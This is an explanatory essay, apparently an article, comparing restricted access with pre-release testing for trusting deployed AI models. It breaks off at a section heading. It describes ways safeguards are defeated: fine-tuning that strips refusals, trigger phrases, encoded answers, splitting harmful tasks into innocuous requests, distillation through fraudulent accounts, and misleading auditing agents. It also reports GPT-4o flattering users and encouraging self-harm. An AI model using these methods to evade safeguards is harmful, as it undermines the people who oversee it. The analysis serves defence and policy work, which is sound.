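# Restricting access to a model or testing it before release: two routes to trusting a deployed AI model

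## What are the two routes to trusting a model?

General-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, explain laboratory methods and carry out long tasks on a computer, and some people will want to use those abilities to do harm. A developer can limit that harm in two ways. It can restrict access by keeping the model on its own servers, deciding who may use or change it, and cutting off anyone who abuses it. Or it can test the model on expected uses and feared misuses, and release it only if the results are good enough. Large developers usually do some of both, but the grounds for trust differ, because restricting access gives the developer continuing control over what people do with the model, while testing provides evidence about the model itself.

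### Weights and fine-tuning

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by neurons, that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process in which the network works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the result when the network makes a mistake. The trained weights are stored as a very large file of numbers, and anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model.

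The first stage of training, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the next stage, fine-tuning, the developer or someone else with access trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, which changes its weights. A hospital supplier might fine-tune a model on radiological images. Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model again. Fine-tuning is also much cheaper than pre-training. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 on fine-tuning one of its models.

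Holding a model's weights gives someone much more power than sending it prompts. A prompt changes only the text that goes in, and the answer comes back through whatever checks the provider has installed. Someone who holds the weights can leave out those checks, read the intermediate values the network computes, and change the weights as often as they like with nobody watching. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, New York University professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it.

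### Four levels of access

Between a secret model and a public one lies a range of arrangements, and four of them matter most here.

The narrowest form of access is prompting through a service, either in a chat application or through an API (an application programming interface, which lets a customer's own software send requests). The customer can change the prompt and perhaps a few settings, while the provider keeps nearly all other control. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability, a host can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update its safeguards and discontinue the model. Anthropic used some of these powers when it banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*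 (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI reversed a faulty model update. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. However, the provider sees only requests and answers, not what customers do with the answers.

Hosted fine-tuning lets customers shape a model's behaviour as well as its input. The customer supplies training examples, the provider runs the training on its own servers, and the customer then sends prompts to the altered model. Customers get only the options that the provider's interface exposes, as *Federated Foundation Language Model Post-Training Should Focus on Open-Source Models* (2025) points out. Often that means training an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the base model stays unchanged. The provider can inspect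 the examples, refuse a job, monitor how the customer uses the altered model and withdraw it. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warns that fine-tuning through an API can override safeguards even in a hosted model.

Vetted access to the model's internals is mainly for outside evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, grade it by depth:

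- With black-box access, evaluators send queries and read outputs. They may get more than the public does, such as a version without refusal training.
- With grey-box access, they also see some internals, for instance the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, and they can fine-tune on data of their own.
- With white-box access, they can read and alter the model's internal values and set their own training objective.

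A white-box evaluator can therefore change nearly as much as someone who has downloaded the weights, but the weights can stay on the developer's servers. Evaluators work on site or through a controlled interface, their accounts expire, their actions are logged, and the developer can end the arrangement. Charnock and colleagues note that such deep access could still help a dishonest evaluator reconstruct parts of the model.

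Two arrangements from late 2026 show how much the terms for outside testers vary. Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, company laptops and access close to an employee's, and waived its right to block what they publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of each team and can choose which staff they speak to. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes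 the choice of assessors but thinks the deal falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. One of the four, Apollo Research, may still publish unfavourable findings and explain how any redactions limit its conclusions. The two routes conflict here, because the control over access that makes restriction work also lets a developer decide how much an outside tester can find out.

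At the last level, anyone may download the weights. Users can then fine-tune the model, merge it with others, remove its safety mechanisms, connect it to tools and share the result, all without the developer's knowledge. The developer cannot block any of this or revoke a copy. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. If that model had turned out to have a similar flaw, OpenAI could have published a better version, but it could not have recalled the first. Platforms can remove the copies they host, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, though a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release. Developers accept this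 loss of control because open weights have benefits, including independent research and the freedom to run a model without sending private data to anyone.

### Safeguards in the model and around it

Bengio and colleagues call GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Safeguards can also be applied at either level. Model-level safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, are built into the weights. System-level safeguards are added around the model and include input and output filters, monitoring and account bans.

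On a hosted service, a harmful request has to get past both the model's refusal training and the provider's monitoring and account bans. Someone who downloads the model gets the refusal training but is not subject to the monitoring or bans. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and this may well prevent accidents, but Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial for the user to disable. That leaves only the refusal training, which can be removed by training the model further.

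How long a protection lasts depends partly on its type. A model that refuses questions about a pathogen may still contain the relevant knowledge. If the developer instead filtered the material out of the training data, the model may never have learned it, so a modified copy would reveal less. Tse and colleagues rate such filtering among the most durable defences now available, but add that users can still supply the missing information when they use the model.

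### What the tests measure

"Testing a model" covers at least three activities. A capability test measures how much a model can do at its best. Evaluators work to draw out that performance, a process called elicitation, and may use a version without refusal training or filters, because refusals would hide what the model can do. A behaviour test examines what the model tends to do in given circumstances, such as whether it refuses, misleads its user, or goes beyond its instructions when working alone. A safeguard test measures how much effort an adversary needs to get past the protections.

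Confusing these three kinds of test leads to bad inferences. A model that declines to help with a cyberattack has passed a behaviour test, but its refusal doesn't show whether it is capable of helping. Charnock and colleagues point out that some developers report capability results only with the safeguards switched on. Such results can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if somebody bypassed those safeguards. None of the three kinds of test can cover every input, because evaluators can only sample from the enormous number of prompts that users might send.

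### One set of weights, a system, or every version

It also matters which system the evidence describes. Suppose that evaluators give model A a thousand harmful requests, and it refuses them all. That is a finding about one set of weights. The developer then builds A into a product with an input filter and web access. The refusals are still useful evidence about the product, but they are no longer complete, because web access may let it do things that A alone could not. Someone then obtains A's weights, fine-tunes them and publishes a modified copy, B, which answers the same requests.

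The thousand refusals still accurately describe A, but they are no evidence that B will refuse, because the fine-tuning changed the property that the evaluators had measured. The results of a capability test might carry over better. If A lacked the knowledge to answer even with its refusals removed, then B probably lacks it too, unless whoever made B added the knowledge during fine-tuning. So after an open release, the claim that needs support covers not just A but every version that someone could make from it with the skill, data and money they have.

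Tse and colleagues judge a closed model by the capability of the system as its provider runs it, and an open-weight model by the most capability a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. On their account, the same capability can therefore be tolerable in a hosted model but too dangerous to release in an open-weight one. Closed models can also differ from the versions that were tested. Hosted fine-tuning produces derived versions, and a developer may keep changing a model after giving evaluators their copy, so the version it releases is not quite the one they tested.

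Many modified copies like B exist. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a label for models altered to stop them refusing requests. The results may include near-duplicates and weak models, so the count is a poor measure of danger. It is consistent, though, with Casper and colleagues, who describe thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

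### Who the attacker is

Whether a protection is good enough depends on whom it has to stop. Determined attackers are hard to stop because they look for weaknesses, try repeatedly, and will use money and skill to succeed. Their resources vary widely, and Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of actor by the resources they have.

- Ordinary users do not modify weights. They run existing software and rely on methods that others have published for getting past safeguards.
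- Skilled developers have a single powerful machine and publicly available tools for fine-tuning and editing models.
- Professional teams have the engineering capacity to fine-tune a whole model and to build agents and other systems around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a model developer.

Tse and colleagues argue that the risk of a release can't be estimated by counting how many people belong to each type, because the types interact. Most people are ordinary users, and few of them could remove a safeguard themselves. But a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model once and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run directly. A safeguard that 99 people in 100 cannot remove may therefore protect very little if the hundredth shares a copy of the model without it.

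People also publish prompts that defeat the refusals of models on closed services. But there the provider can correct the fault for all its customers at once and ban the accounts involved, whereas published weights stay as they are. Size limits the spread somewhat, because the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. Tse and colleagues therefore think the risk of frontier open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Someone with only a laptop can't do much with such a model unless somebody else runs it for them.

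We have to judge both routes against these people, especially those at the top of the list. We need to ask what restricting access can prevent, what testing can establish in advance, and whether either works against an attacker with the skill, money and patience to keep trying.

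## What does keeping the weights closed prevent?

Software usually reaches its users as a copy, which they can change as well as run. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that AI developers should let people use a model without giving them what they would need to alter or rebuild it. A trained model is a file that people can inspect, copy and share, but a developer can keep the file and still let others use the model. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to approved users through a website and an API. OpenAI did this partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared that people would use an open copy to mass-produce disinformation.

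This arrangement, which Shevlane calls structured access, requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what purpose. Some are built into the software, such as training that steers the model away from certain answers, and others are part of the procedure for getting access. A developer that doesn't want its model making medical diagnoses could remove medicine from the training data, or simply vet its customers and turn away those who want diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls keep people from changing the model or building their own version. Without them the use controls don't last, because a user who can retrain the model can remove any restrictions the developer built into it.

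Publishing only part of a model is a poor substitute for restricting access to it. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The release didn't work on its own, but users who found replacement code online could generate text with it, including offensive text. Shevlane concludes that partial disclosure can't limit people to the good uses of a tool, because they either know too little to use it at all or enough to use it however they like.

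### On a server or on the user's machine

Shevlane favours keeping the model on servers that its users don't control, where the developer can set rules, check whether customers follow them, limit the number of queries, and change the rules later. OpenAI generally allowed some uses of GPT-3 (such as extracting keywords), banned others (such as spam), and judged others case by case (such as writing social media posts). It could enforce these rules only because it could see the queries. The developer can even let users change the model under supervision, including through hosted fine-tuning, though this again exposes the model to tampering.

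When a model runs on the user's own machine, every protection has to be delivered with it. Shevlane surveys methods that researchers had already proposed: disguising the network's structure, making its performance collapse if anyone alters the weights, or encrypting the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key. A developer could also issue licences that expire. Some products have to run locally, since a self-driving car, for example, can't depend on a constant internet connection. But Shevlane considers local protections less secure, and the developer still can't see what people do with the model.

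One objection to structured access is that it gives a lot of power to companies that also want to sell access. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He adds that open release lets each user do as they please with a model but gives them no say over what others do with it, so it doesn't spread power in the democratic sense. That is a fair reply to people who equate downloading with democracy. But the outside governance he had in mind was a proposal, and his reply doesn't show that companies will decide well in the meantime.

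### What closure makes possible

Keeping the weights closed prevents direct tampering, because outsiders cannot retrain or edit weights they do not have. The other benefits come from requiring every request to go through the developer's servers.

Several of Anthropic's safeguards depend on keeping the weights closed. In May 2025, the company introduced a stricter set, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the aims were to make its models harder to use for catastrophic harm and to protect the weights from theft. One of Anthropic's Risk Reports lists its measures: real-time classifiers (automatic filters), offline monitoring, access controls, payments to people who report flaws, threat intelligence, rapid response, and security for the weights. The filters, monitoring, and access controls work only while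 the model stays hosted.

Keeping the weights closed only makes these protections possible, and the developer still has to switch them on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where outside workers converse with models and rate them. Roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the actors in Anthropic's lower category of weapons threat, which covers known rather than novel weapons. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report of the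 same name. A closed model can therefore run unfiltered for a long time without anyone intending it, but Anthropic could still fix the fault because the traffic ran through its own systems.

The same control lets a provider ban customers and withdraw a faulty model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control permanently. Shevlane thinks this matters because the effects of a technology are hard to forecast and depend on things that change after release, such as what other tools exist and how inclined people are toward misuse. Recipients also pass information on, so a developer that shares weights with a few selected recipients can't be sure the weights won't spread further.

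Suppose a developer can't tell whether a model is dangerous. If it keeps the model closed for a year and the model proves harmless, it can publish the weights then, and the world has lost a year of the benefits. If it publishes them at once and the model proves dangerous, it can't get the copies back. A developer therefore needs stronger evidence to open a model than to keep it closed a while longer, though opening it may still be the better choice if a year's benefits are large and the danger is small.

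### Stealing the weights

A thief can take that decision away from the developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024), counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. According to the report, weights are an attractive target because stealing them avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief then needs only the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

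RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
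| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
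| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production, eight independent layers |

The levels reflect expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about the value of limiting how fast data can leave the servers. In principle, this would make a frontier model slow to copy, because it takes up terabytes. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Part of the difficulty is that customers expect to reach the model over the internet at any hour, so developers cannot simply disconnect it.

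A developer also can't keep its weights safe by defending against only one kind of attack. Excellent software security doesn't help if an employee takes a bribe or if a second, poorly guarded copy of the weights exists. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that AI companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expects this to become less common. This practice would not meet even SL2 under RAND's scheme.

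In February 2026, Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework that ties its safeguards to what its models can do. Anthropic (2026) reports that ASL-3 proved feasible at a reasonable cost, but that the stronger protections it had planned for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. It cites RAND's assessment of SL5 as an example. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pausing if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, and it now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the company's security must now cover insider threats and that it recommends SL4 for the industry, though this doesn't mean that Anthropic has reached SL4 itself. Anthropic's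 own goals include "moonshot" research into information security, which suggests that it doesn't regard existing methods as enough.

Keeping the weights closed stops all ordinary users from taking them, and a developer with good security can expect to stop most criminals from stealing them. It also slows intelligence agencies, but RAND's analysis gives little reason to think that it would stop one that made a particular model its top priority. The developer might not learn of such a theft until much later, because most intruders this skilled remain undiscovered for years.

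A rival can also steal the knowledge of how to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to this knowledge and identifies 44 ways it can leak. It is harder to lock away than a file of weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can be passed on in a short conversation. The rival would still need the data and computing power to train its own model.

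### Copying a model through its answers

Someone who wants to copy a model can also collect its answers instead of taking its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Shevlane anticipated that outsiders might do it too and suggested limiting the number of queries each user may send.

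In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, and reported that all three targeted Claude's strongest skills, such as coding, tool use and reasoning through long tasks. That is roughly 700 exchanges per account, so a per-user quota is a weak defence against a copier with enough accounts to keep the activity on each one unremarkable. Banning accounts didn't end the campaigns either, because resellers replaced each banned account with a new one. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

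These are one company's accusations against its competitors. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses, payment patterns and other technical records, sometimes with corroboration from industry partners. It also uses the episode to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting for Fortune, places the accusations in a long-running dispute over what counts as fraud and what is standard industry practice. There is better evidence of how much the accused companies collected than of how much they gained from it. Anthropic asserts that the rivals' advances depend in significant part on extraction from American models, but its announcement contains no measurement of how much the answers improved the rivals' models. Most of RAND's experts had also agreed that nobody could say with confidence how feasible such attacks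 were.

The copier gets an improved model of its own, not the original. This still matters for safety, because the copier chooses which safeguards to add, and Anthropic thinks an illicit copy is unlikely to keep the original's. If the copier then publishes the improved model's weights, the copied abilities become available to everyone, and the gap between open and closed models narrows.

Few attackers can do this at scale, because they need thousands of accounts and, above all, the chips to train a large model on what they collect. The attackers are therefore probably other AI developers rather than criminals or lone users. Keeping the weights closed slows them and lets the model's developer detect them when monitoring works, but it hasn't stopped them. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse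 of AI* (2026), published in September, still lists distillation among seven areas of harm, and its only case involving the company's Fable or Mythos-class models was illicit distillation.

### Misuse through prompts alone

Many attackers don't need a copy of the weights, because they can get what they need by asking the deployed model. Refusals and filters can miss a harmful project if most of its requests look harmless. A man who detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and fireworks law, but had not directly asked how to build a bomb.

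*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has a weak open model with little knowledge that will answer anything, and access to a strong closed model with extensive knowledge that refuses dangerous questions. The attacker splits the work into innocuous-looking requests to the strong model and uses the weak one to combine the answers. The paper measures the attacker's gain as misuse uplift, which is the share of harmful tasks completed this way minus the share the weak model completes alone.

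Existing tests were unsuitable for this because weak models could already pass many of them and strong models often didn't refuse the questions. Brown and colleagues therefore had a model write 4,800 questions and kept those that passed three filters. Several strong models had to agree on the answer, safety-trained models had to refuse the question, and weak models had to get it wrong in at least four of five runs. About one per cent passed, including 50 multiple-choice questions in biology. The table gives the percentage of these questions that the attacker answered correctly using the researchers' strongest version of the spread-out approach.

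| Closed model | Asked directly | Work spread over many requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 81.2 |

The models that refused most when asked directly lost the most protection. GPT-5 went from almost no correct answers to about half. Refusals still had some effect, since the two strictest models also gave the covert attacker the least help, and GPT-5 answered only about 48 per cent of the innocuous-looking requests. The attacker's gain did not come simply from asking more questions, because splitting up the work made the results worse on harmless tasks, which the strong model would answer directly.

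For the strictest models, the uplift is smaller than the difference between the two columns, because guessing alone earns marks on a multiple-choice test and the weak model scored close to chance. The results also depend on an answer key based on agreement between models, and answering a biology question correctly is a long way from making a working weapon. None of the seven closed models was one that Anthropic had put behind its ASL-3 filters, so the result may not apply to a service with stronger protection. The benchmark does show that a low score on direct questions isn't a reliable measure of how little a closed model will help.

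Brown and colleagues also tested whether a provider could detect the attacker. They scored each detector by its probability of ranking a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A standard filter applied to each prompt separately scored 0.60, which rose to 0.76 after training on examples of this attack. A larger model scored 0.71 on separate prompts and 0.86 on each user's most suspicious prompts taken together. However, an attacker who expected the monitoring could still cause many more false alarms about innocent users.

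Judging users rather than prompts works only if the provider knows which prompts come from the same person. This kind of monitoring can detect a lone attacker with one account, but a well-funded group may avoid it by using many accounts. Anthropic found a single reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Stolen credentials also hide who is sending the prompts. In its September report, Anthropic describes criminals who used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so their prompts came from a legitimate customer's account.

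The same report covers suspected state-sponsored groups, spyware sellers, fraudsters and politically motivated individuals whose activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One operation, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, with much of the work automated. Keeping the weights closed didn't stop these people from starting, but it gave Anthropic records from which it could identify them and allowed it to cut them off. Neither would have been possible if they had been running a downloaded model. The report contains only selected cases that Anthropic found, so we can't tell from it how many others went unnoticed.

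Banning an account may not affect a system that is already deployed. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a surveillance system that ran on local models on its operator's premises. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not affect the deployed system.

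## Can customers be allowed to fine-tune a closed model safely?

Hosted fine-tuning is an exception to the rule that outsiders can't change a closed model, because the customer's data determines how the tuned version behaves. A law firm might use the service to get contract summaries in its house style, while an attacker might use it to get a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. Both send the provider a file of example conversations, and the provider has to tell the attacker's file from the law firm's.

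Published experiments have shown that hosted fine-tuning can remove safeguards from closed models. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) describes one such experiment on OpenAI's service. Whether customers can fine-tune safely depends on how much the provider's checks catch.

### One job from upload to use

Suppose a manufacturer wants a model that answers questions about its products. The manufacturer writes example prompts with the answers it wants and uploads them. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50.

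The provider screens the customer's training file before training starts. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud, describes a filter for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm in *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. If the filter finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer learns which categories were responsible. OpenAI also rejects files. In a forum post, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer reports that OpenAI turned down a file in which its public moderation tool had flagged nothing.

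Screening training data catches openly harmful text, but it misses files whose examples each look harmless but together teach the model something harmful. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran eight malicious datasets through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of them. In one dataset where 1% of the examples were malicious, the tool flagged none of those but did flag some harmless examples, such as a passage about people's fear of death.

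The provider also decides which models customers may tune and by what method. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists four methods. Customers can tune GPT-4.1 models on example answers or on pairs of better and worse answers, tune GPT-4o on images, or have a grader score the attempts of o4-mini, a reasoning model. Unlike a white-box evaluator, they can't edit the weights directly or write their own training procedure. These are all older models, so an attacker who removes GPT-4.1's refusals gains only GPT-4.1's capabilities. This limit works even when the provider fails to notice the attack, but it also prevents honest customers from tuning the best models. OpenAI doesn't say that it chose the list for safety.

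Once training ends, the provider tests the tuned model. OpenAI checks it in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence, sexual content involving minors and advice on illegal acts. If failures in any category exceed that category's preset threshold, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment. Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and applies thresholds that customers can't change. Such tests can detect damage even when the training data looked harmless.

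But these are behaviour tests on a sample of prompts. They can miss a backdoor, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. They also don't measure capability, which fine-tuning can raise. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) mentions that fine-tuning GPT-4o on expert demonstrations produced a record score at the time on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software. A model that had become better at finding exploitable faults might pass all 13 categories if it still answered the test prompts properly. (A developer can also tune a model maliciously itself to learn how dangerous it could become, but it would do that before offering the model to customers.)

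When they announced fine-tuning for GPT-4o, Peng, Allard and Heidel said that OpenAI continuously runs automated safety tests on tuned models and monitors how customers use them. Monitoring after deployment covers real requests, so it can catch behaviour that no earlier test provoked, but it may still miss a harmful exchange if the tuned model has learned to disguise its answers as ordinary text.

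If the provider finds abuse, it can withdraw access. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes sanctions that range from blocking one end user of a customer's application to cutting off the customer's whole organisation after repeated violations. OpenAI asks customers to make sure blocked users don't open another account. Withdrawing access ends the use of the tuned model, but the user keeps the answers already collected.

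### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Customers can also damage a model's safeguards by accident. A model's refusals depend on the same weights that fine-tuning adjusts, and ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to preserve those refusals. For example, a customer might fine-tune a model on 5,000 polite, complete answers to questions about washing machines. Because none of these examples is a refusal, they train the model only to answer.

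*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined this with two base models, two general-purpose datasets and 150 tuned versions. The loss of safety depended on the datasets' content, though neither dataset was designed to cause harm. Egler and colleagues saw a milder case when they tuned a model on text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data. The tuned model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, but its answers were not very helpful or coherent.

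This is why screening the data can't be enough. Even a perfect detector of malicious files would pass the washing-machine file, because nothing in it is malicious. The provider can find the damage only by testing the tuned model.

Those tests are noisy. In the 2025 experiments, harmfulness scores changed when only the random seed did, which is the arbitrary number that fixes the chance elements of training. Scores also varied with the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. If a tuned model is close to a threshold, a second run on the same file could therefore give the opposite verdict. The provider's own test can change too. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another forum post, a customer reports that a dataset that had passed OpenAI's checks later failed them with the same seed and settings. A reply said that OpenAI had since released an update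 to prevent this.

Because the provider runs the training, it can intervene there instead of blocking the model. Researchers have proposed mixing examples of good refusals into the customer's data, removing the examples that do the most damage, and adjusting the model's internal values during training. A provider could apply these methods to every job without first deciding whether the customer means harm, which makes them attractive for cases where the damage is unintended.

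### An agent that audits each job

The checks so far examine the data or the tuned model, but rarely use one to investigate the other. Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent to do this, an AI model that investigates a fine-tuning job before deployment and gives it a risk score from 0 to 10, with evidence. They used Claude Sonnet 4 without special training. The more capable Claude Opus 4 was unsuitable because its ASL-3 protections made it refuse to handle some of the dangerous material and coded text.

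The agent receives the dataset, the original model and the tuned model. It can read training examples one at a time, or ask other models to summarise the whole file so that it doesn't miss a few bad lines. It can also put the same question to both models and compare the answers, write and run code, and test either model on a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. Most usefully, it can adapt those requests to test its suspicions. If the training examples suggest that a certain phrase switches off the refusals, the agent can add that phrase to the requests and see whether the tuned model starts to comply. A fixed test would not include the phrase, and several of the malicious models looked fairly safe on the standard benchmark.

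The researchers tested 13 models, all fine-tuned from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service. Eight reproduced published attacks, and the researchers confirmed that each attack worked before including it. The other five were trained on legitimate data: two general collections of helpful answers, a set about proteins and disease, the Kashmiri text, and insecure code written for teaching. With each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of harmless ones.

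With all its tools, the agent caught 90 of the 160 malicious cases (56.2%) at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It caught each attack at least some of the time. The table shows the percentage of malicious cases caught with different tools at different false-alarm rates.

| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, without the data | 0 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
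| The data alone | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| The data and both models | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| The same, plus the adaptable benchmark | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| The same, plus summaries of the data | 0 | 4.2 | 59.5 |
| The same, plus running code | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

Access to the data matters most. An agent that can only query the models finds almost nothing, because it has no information about what to look for. The middle column varies erratically, probably because there were few harmless audits. Adding summaries cuts detection from 47.7% to 4.2%, and then adding code raises it to 56.2%, while the last column barely changes. At the 1% false-alarm rate, one audit in 100 scored a harmless model at 9 or above. Raising the threshold enough to exclude that one audit would have cut detections from 90 to about 10.

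So the headline figure is fragile. The 100 harmless audits covered only five models, so they were not independent. Even if they had been, one false alarm would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate from well under 0.1% to about 5%. The study shows that an agent can find attacks that content filters miss, including some in which the model's harmful answers were encoded, but a provider can't learn from it how many honest customers the agent would accuse.

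A second version of the agent, which looks steadier, had ten agents audit the same job separately. Another agent then read their reports, investigated further and gave the final score. With only the data and the two models, this version caught 49.4% of malicious cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. A single audit with the same access took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average tuning job cost $120. Ten or eleven audits would presumably cost around $10, which a provider could probably afford for at least its riskier jobs.

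The agent missed some attacks and also flagged some harmless models. It did worst on an attack whose data contained no visible hint of its purpose. Among the harmless models, it gave high scores to the one trained on proteins and disease because it mistook the data for false medical information. Some other alarms were partly justified, since the Kashmiri model had lost some of its refusals. A deeper difficulty is that a skilled auditor can make even a harmless model misbehave and then blame the fine-tuning.

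Egler and colleagues expect attackers to adapt by using data the agent can't interpret or by adding text to the file meant to mislead it. Their own attempts to distract the agent failed, but they think a sophisticated attacker might succeed. They conclude that attackers can still frequently evade the agent and that it isn't ready for production.

### Watching the tuned model from inside

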